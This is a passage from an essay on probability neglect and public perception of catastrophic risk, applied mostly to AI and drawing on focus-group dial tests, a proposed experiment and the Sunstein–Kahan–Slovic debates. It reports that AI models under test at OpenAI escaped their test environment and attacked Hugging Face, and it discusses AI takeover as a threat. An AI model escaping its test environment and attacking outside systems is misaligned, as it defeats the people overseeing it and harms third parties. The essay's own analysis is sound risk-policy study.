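At Harvard, newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about it raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that personal stories had larger effects on people who knew less about the issue, which makes the Harvard result more believable. However, Kestin and Soares did not question the audience again weeks later, so the change may not have lasted, and Soares was reporting on the effect of his own talk.

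### Warnings from company leaders and a real incident

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who run AI companies. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the research firm Engagious tried using these warnings in dial tests. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages win them over. Engagious ran two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

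The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Distrust of the speakers may be part of the reason. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the obvious reply to a company's warning about powerful AI is to ask why the company is racing to build it. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), Musk's warnings made an impression on many respondents, but most did not trust him to manage the risk.

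It is hard to separate the effect of a message from the effect of who says it. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, showed voters quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Voters agreed most with a quotation from Pope Leo XIV, followed by one from Senator Josh Hawley. A follow-up that named the speakers for half the voters would show how much the speaker's identity matters.

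For the August round, Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with an account of a real event. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). According to Engagious, the account had a sizable persuasive effect, and both conservatives and liberals stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as scaremongering. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and it horrified many of them.

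Because Engagious removed the leaders and added the incident at the same time, either change could have helped. The firm also replaced a claim that AI was making people dumber with a more popular one, that AI was dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are usually small, and people in them influence one another. The summary gives no group sizes or dial scores, so "sizable" is Engagious's own judgment.

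The result is still plausible because the Hugging Face incident, unlike the leaps in mathematics, is a precedent for people losing control of AI. Booth reports that the incident did limited immediate damage, but observers called it the first real instance of a loss of control that researchers had long feared. Such an event can have signal value and gives people an example to remember.

But people can only remember an incident they have heard of. Most of Engagious's participants had not heard of this one three or four weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, even though it was in the news and experts were calling it a "warning shot". A precedent can persuade people once someone explains it, even if it attracts little attention on its own.

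People may support regulation even if they don't find catastrophe plausible. In the July round, participants backed all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives preferred specific measures, such as requiring a way to switch AI systems off in a crisis, over "more regulation" in general.

### The missing test of probability neglect

No published experiment appears to have tested probability neglect directly for AI catastrophe, by varying both the stated probability of the catastrophe and how vividly the text describes it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a partial test, which randomly assigned AI experts to one of four readings, including a vivid scenario set in the near future and a news article that did not mention existential risk. But the readings differed in author and argument as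 well as vividness, and the design did not vary the stated probability separately. Ashkinaze and colleagues made risks feel closer without varying their stated probability.

A basic version of the experiment would need only four randomly assigned groups. Instead of inventing odds, the researchers could use the two median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 in the 2022 forecasting tournament. They could truthfully tell half the participants that one group of forecasters put the chance at 3%, and the other half that one group put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Everyone would read about AI systems taking control and killing everyone. Within each half, one group would read two dry sentences about this outcome, and the other would read a scene from one family's last day. Each participant would then divide a $10 bonus between themselves and an organization that works to prevent such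 a catastrophe. Afterwards, the researchers would tell everyone both estimates.

The invented averages below show how the explanations would differ.

| Explanation | Plain, 0.38% | Plain, 3% | Vivid, 0.38% | Vivid, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People respond in proportion to probability | $0.50 | $4.00 | $0.50 | $4.00 |
| People are insensitive with or without strong emotion | $2.00 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
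| Vividness causes probability neglect | $0.50 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.20 |

The researchers would also have to ask people what they thought the probability was, because many would not believe the figure they had read. In AI Impacts' test, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A reader commenting on the results suggested that this was because the argument mentioned a 5% chance, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%. If the vivid scene raised donations to nearly the same level at both odds while people's estimates still differed, probability neglect would explain the result better than the availability heuristic. The question about probability should come after the donation, so that it doesn't prompt people to think about the odds while deciding.

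The researchers should also publish the full spread of donations, since an average would hide a split like the one in bids for insurance. A fifth group that read about something unrelated would show how much people give without any warning.

The experiment would need to be large, because it would test whether changing the odds has a different effect in the vivid version than in the plain one. With equal groups, this comparison has twice the standard error of a simple comparison between the two odds, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people. Sunstein's arsenic study had about 20 students in each group, while an experiment the size of Hoes and Gilardi's third would have 1,200.

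To learn whether the vivid version also held people's attention over time, the researchers could ask the same people a month later, without mentioning AI, what they thought were the greatest dangers facing the country.

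## Arguments over whether dread and neglect are mistakes

If readers of the vivid scene in this experiment gave as much when the chance was 0.38% as when it was 3%, they would be neglecting probability, but that would not settle whether they were wrong to. Some scholars think that public reactions to risk contain good reasons that experts leave out, while others think that many of these reactions are plain errors. The disagreement matters because a democratic government ought to respect its citizens' values but has much less reason to act on their mistakes.

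### Rival rationalities

Slovic's surveys found that laypeople and experts rate risks differently, but he did not conclude that the laypeople were confused. Experts mostly count deaths, while laypeople also consider whether the people exposed agreed to the risk, can control it, and are the ones who benefit from it. A town may reasonably be more bothered by ten deaths from a factory's pollution than by ten deaths among mountaineers. In Slovic's view, each side "must respect the insights and intelligence of the other".

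Sunstein agrees that governments should take particular care over risks that fall on poor people. But he thinks the public worries far more than experts do about sharks, nuclear power and terrorism largely because people ignore probability. Liking something can reduce worry instead, so fans of herbal cures or organic food may not think about the risks at all.

One of his examples is hard to explain by values. In a 1993 study by Eric Johnson and colleagues, people offered to pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered every cause. The broader policy also covers terrorism, so the narrower one can't be worth more, however much someone hates terrorism.

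Other evidence fits both views. People reacted more strongly to nuclear waste than to equally dangerous radon. Zeckhauser and Sunstein treat indignation at those who impose a risk as a cause of overreaction, but on Slovic's view that indignation could be a fair complaint about the lack of consent.

Caring more about unfair deaths doesn't justify reacting equally to large and small risks. Suppose a person would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and $10 to remove a 1-in-1-million risk. If a death seems three times as bad when nobody consented to the danger, the payments should rise to $300 and $30, which still gives the larger risk ten times as much. But someone may also think that exposing people without their consent is wrong in itself, whatever the odds of harm, and be willing to pay $500 to put it right. Adding $500 to the original payments gives $600 and $510, which looks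 like probability neglect but isn't. Researchers could test for this objection by asking how people would feel about harmless waste that a company had dumped without permission.

Consent can't explain the results of the experiments on drugs, in which many people seemed to disregard probability even though nobody had wronged the patient. Sunstein is therefore probably right that some of the public's reaction is error, but Slovic is right that a difference between public and expert rankings alone doesn't prove it.

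### The cultural critique and Sunstein's answer

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, criticized Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* for overlooking culture. Many of the fiercest American arguments about risk, such as those over guns and climate change, divide the public, and mental shortcuts that everyone shares can't easily explain why. Kahan and his colleagues proposed that people form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their view of how society should work, a tendency they call cultural cognition. For example, someone who values free markets may doubt that a factory's smoke is harmful, because accepting it would justify regulation, while someone who distrusts big business may readily believe it.

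Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality, the limits on people's information and reasoning. People who know little about a hazard rely on others like themselves, and so pick up their errors. He thought officials should consider people's values but could properly ignore their factual mistakes.

In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan reports that in ten years of his team's studies, the people most disposed to careful, effortful reasoning were the most divided over climate change, fracking and the carrying of concealed handguns. If limited reasoning caused these disagreements, those people should be less divided than others.

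In one of the team's experiments, participants had to interpret a table of invented results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When it was about gun control and crime, being good with numbers helped a great deal if the right answer suited a person's politics, but hardly at all if it didn't.

These are Kahan's findings about his own theory, and they concern the most politically divisive risks. On less divisive ones, such as radiation from mobile phones, he found that people who knew more science tended to agree with scientists whatever their politics. In the Norfolk survey, culture only weakly predicted individual risk ratings. Culture therefore seems to explain one important class of disputes. A gap has opened between American liberals and conservatives over AI and extinction, which suggests AI may be joining that class.

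Even if culture shapes a belief, the law need not respect it. Kahan and Slovic (2006) argued in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that it sometimes should, but conceded that they had overstated their position if they seemed to want respect for every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken.

One way to decide whether dread or neglect is a mistake is to ask what people would want if they accepted the facts. A resident who opposes a chemical plant only because they think it causes cancer would drop the objection on learning that it doesn't. A resident who also thinks the plant gives one company too much power over the town would still object, because cancer rates have no bearing on that concern.

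### When small risks are worth ignoring

People have limited attention, so it can be sensible to ignore some real dangers. Sunstein gives the example of a 1-in-500,000 risk of death. One person may do best to disregard it, but if 200 million people face it, the expected toll is 400 deaths, and it deserves a good deal of attention from a government.

If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the top of the range regulators usually accept, removing the risk is worth only $20 to each person, which would hardly justify spending an evening reading about it. Removing it is worth $4 billion to the whole population, and the government can pay a few specialists to investigate once for everyone.

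This defence of individuals is weaker when a small risk recurs and the precaution is easy, such as fastening a seatbelt, which takes a few seconds. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they would not wear a seatbelt after hearing that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. Two trips a day for 50 years add up to 36,500 trips and a total chance of death of about 1 in 110.

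Ordinary hazards and catastrophes can also differ in ways that expected deaths don't show. If the 1-in-500,000 risk applies to each of the 200 million people independently, close to 400 will die and officials can count them. If it is the chance of a single event that would kill all 200 million, almost certainly nobody will die, and a government that did nothing will almost always appear to have been right.

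### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

Some philosophers argue that even a person with unlimited attention should ignore the tiniest probabilities. Their main reason is that expected utility theory can lead to absurd choices when there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that is the first toss, $4 if it is the second, $8 if it is the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, and so on), so the total is infinite. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would give everything they own to play, even though half of all games pay just $2. In a related puzzle called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. A large enough promise makes handing over the wallet the better bet,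 however little you believe the stranger.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people who follow expected utility theory in such cases will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. He would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this idea in 1714 as a solution to the St Petersburg game, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*.

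Monton's own threshold for ignoring a probability is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is too low to justify dismissing floods, asteroids or AI takeover. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested a much higher one of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. Buffon's threshold would let us ignore the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI when it is given as a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000, but not when it is given as 0.38% by 2100. The threshold therefore needs a rule about which period to use.

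The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) considers the biggest objection to discounting small probabilities to be that repeated risks add up over the long run. Suppose someone ignores all probabilities below one in a million and takes a 1-in-2-million risk of death a million times. Each risk counts as zero, but together they give about a 39% chance of dying. The same problem arises when someone divides a single danger into parts. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding this year, the chance that the flood will begin in any particular minute is about 1 in 53 million, so someone who considered each minute separately could ignore the flood.

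Pruss's remedy limits how much the most extreme outcomes count. He picks a small probability, finds the points beyond which outcomes are that unlikely, and treats anything better or worse as if it lay at those points. Dividing the flood into minutes no longer matters, because the calculation uses the combined chance of losing that much. But Pruss offers no principle for choosing the small probability, which he calls "mysterious".

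Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for discounting: evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely event. This is a good reason to distrust a figure such as one in a trillion, but a weaker reason to replace it with zero, since the true chance could also be much higher.

### Acting on the worst outcome

When nobody can assign a probability, people can follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Many students seemed to do this in the drug experiments. Sunstein accepts the rule under real uncertainty and suggests that the anthrax letters of 2001 may have been such a case. Public fear turned out to be greater than the danger, but officials faced an unknown chance of a major health problem and were right to respond.

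In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi used an example to show that maximin works badly as a general rule. Someone living in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago, which they can reach in time only by plane. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a crash, so maximin, which compares only worst outcomes, requires them to take the dull job. Harsanyi's example assumes that people know crashes are rare, whereas defenders of maximin usually reserve it for cases where the probabilities are unknown. But people are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities, and maximin ignores whatever they do know.

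In his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, governments should take special care over possible catastrophes even when they can't judge their probability reliably, but should still consider what each precaution costs and what new dangers it creates.

AI takeover is an obvious candidate for maximin because experts dispute its probability, though that doesn't make the probability unknown. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction would mean about 30 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people, so the case for some precaution doesn't depend on maximin.

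The hardest problem for rules like maximin is that precautions have worst cases too. A ban on genetically modified crops might prevent ecological damage, but it might also prevent better harvests in a famine. Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems clear only because people fix on one of the dangers and ignore how likely it is. If slowing AI could leave humanity without a defence against a deadly pandemic, then slowing it and pressing ahead might both end in extinction. Maximin then can't be used to choose between them, and people have to compare probabilities.

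Until 1986, American environmental law required agencies facing uncertainty to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the outcome was. In a dispute over a development in Washington State, for example, the worst case was the devastation of a herd of mule deer. The Reagan administration dropped the requirement, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1989. Sunstein sees the change as a sensible guard against probability neglect, since readers might have focused on the dead deer and overlooked the probability. But he grants that describing a worst case can also alert the public to a serious problem it is ignoring.

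### Danger as closeness

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argued in 2015 that probability is the wrong measure of risk. On his modal account, a danger is great if little would have to change for it to happen. He imagines two bombs, each with a 1-in-14-million chance of exploding. One explodes if a certain set of numbers wins the lottery. The other explodes only if several bizarre things happen together, such as the weakest horse winning a famous race by an enormous distance and the Queen saying a sentence in Polish during her next speech. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is riskier, because only a few balls would have to fall differently for it to explode.

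If he is right, some reactions that look like probability neglect are reasonable. People who learn that a reactor avoided a meltdown only because one worker noticed a stuck valve may be right to feel they were in great danger, however rare such failures are. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen found in 2005 that people judge the probability of an accident partly by how close it seemed to come to happening.

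But closeness can't replace probability. If the lottery had 100 possible results instead of 14 million, a few balls would still have to fall differently, yet the bomb would be far more dangerous. Closeness is also hard to measure. One person may think that a single failed safeguard could lead to an AI takeover, while another thinks it would take a long series of failures, and the modal account gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

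### Expert bodies or public deliberation

Sunstein wants governments to "respond to people's reflective values, not to their blunders". He therefore argues that specialists should review proposed laws and that legislatures should leave more decisions to agencies partly shielded from surges of fear. His model is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that checks whether the benefits of new rules justify their costs.

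Kahan and colleagues object that this would not only remove errors but also separate the law from people's ideas of a good society. They prefer procedures that let members of the public regulate risk rationally while respecting one another's outlooks. An experiment that Kahan's team published in 2015 gives some evidence that this is possible. People with strongly pro-market views took evidence about climate change more seriously if they had first read about geoengineering, a remedy that doesn't require limits on industry.

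Expert analysis can reproduce the public's insensitivity to probability. Experts often value safety by asking people what they would pay for small reductions in risk, and the answers barely change with the size of the reduction.

Public discussion may make people's judgments of risk worse. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing a remote risk made people more concerned, even when most of what they heard was reassuring. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found in 1997 that when government and industry gave conflicting information, people put more weight on the more alarming account, whichever side it came from.

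Sunstein thinks even unfounded fear can justify government action, because fear is unpleasant and can be expensive. The scare over mad cow disease, for example, caused several billion dollars of losses. If information fails to calm people and a cheap safety measure would, he thinks the government should take the measure. But regulation can also increase fear by leading people to think there is something to be afraid of, as labels on genetically modified food might.

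A reasonable compromise is for specialists to estimate probabilities and for the public to decide how much consent and fairness matter. This would work well for asteroids, since NASA and the European Space Agency gave similar odds that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. It would work less well for AI, because experts disagree and someone would first have to choose which of them to believe.

### Approving emergency measures in advance

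Insurance records and travel statistics show that people pay more attention to some dangers just after a disaster. Conclusions about emergency laws are inferences from that pattern.

Legislators who wait for a disaster before acting will make decisions when fear is most likely to make them neglect probability, as the airport security measures after the crash of TWA flight 800 suggest. They could instead approve measures in advance and specify what would trigger them. Asteroid warnings already work somewhat like this, since the rule for issuing a notice was in place before astronomers discovered 2024 YR4.

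An observable event would probably be a better trigger for regulatory action on AI than a probability, since experts disagree so much about the odds. For instance, a law could let a regulator suspend a company's tests for 60 days if one of its models escaped and attacked another company's systems.

Both Sunstein and his critics have reasons to favour early decisions. Officials could consider the odds calmly, and the public could settle who may use the powers and who pays for them before the issue becomes a test of political loyalty. Climate change was not especially divisive in the United States in the early 1990s, and the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, seems to have become divisive only after missteps by its manufacturer.

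But few people are paying attention at that stage. Legislators gain little by working on a danger that voters ignore, and the affected companies may shape the rules because nobody else takes part. A small or distant incident may offer the best opportunity to act, since it draws attention without causing panic.

Officials with emergency powers can also neglect probability, and may use those powers at the first frightening false alarm. An expiry date would limit the damage by forcing a new vote after fear had faded. But by then the danger might have fallen below most people's threshold of concern, and legislators could let a useful measure lapse, as households do with flood insurance.
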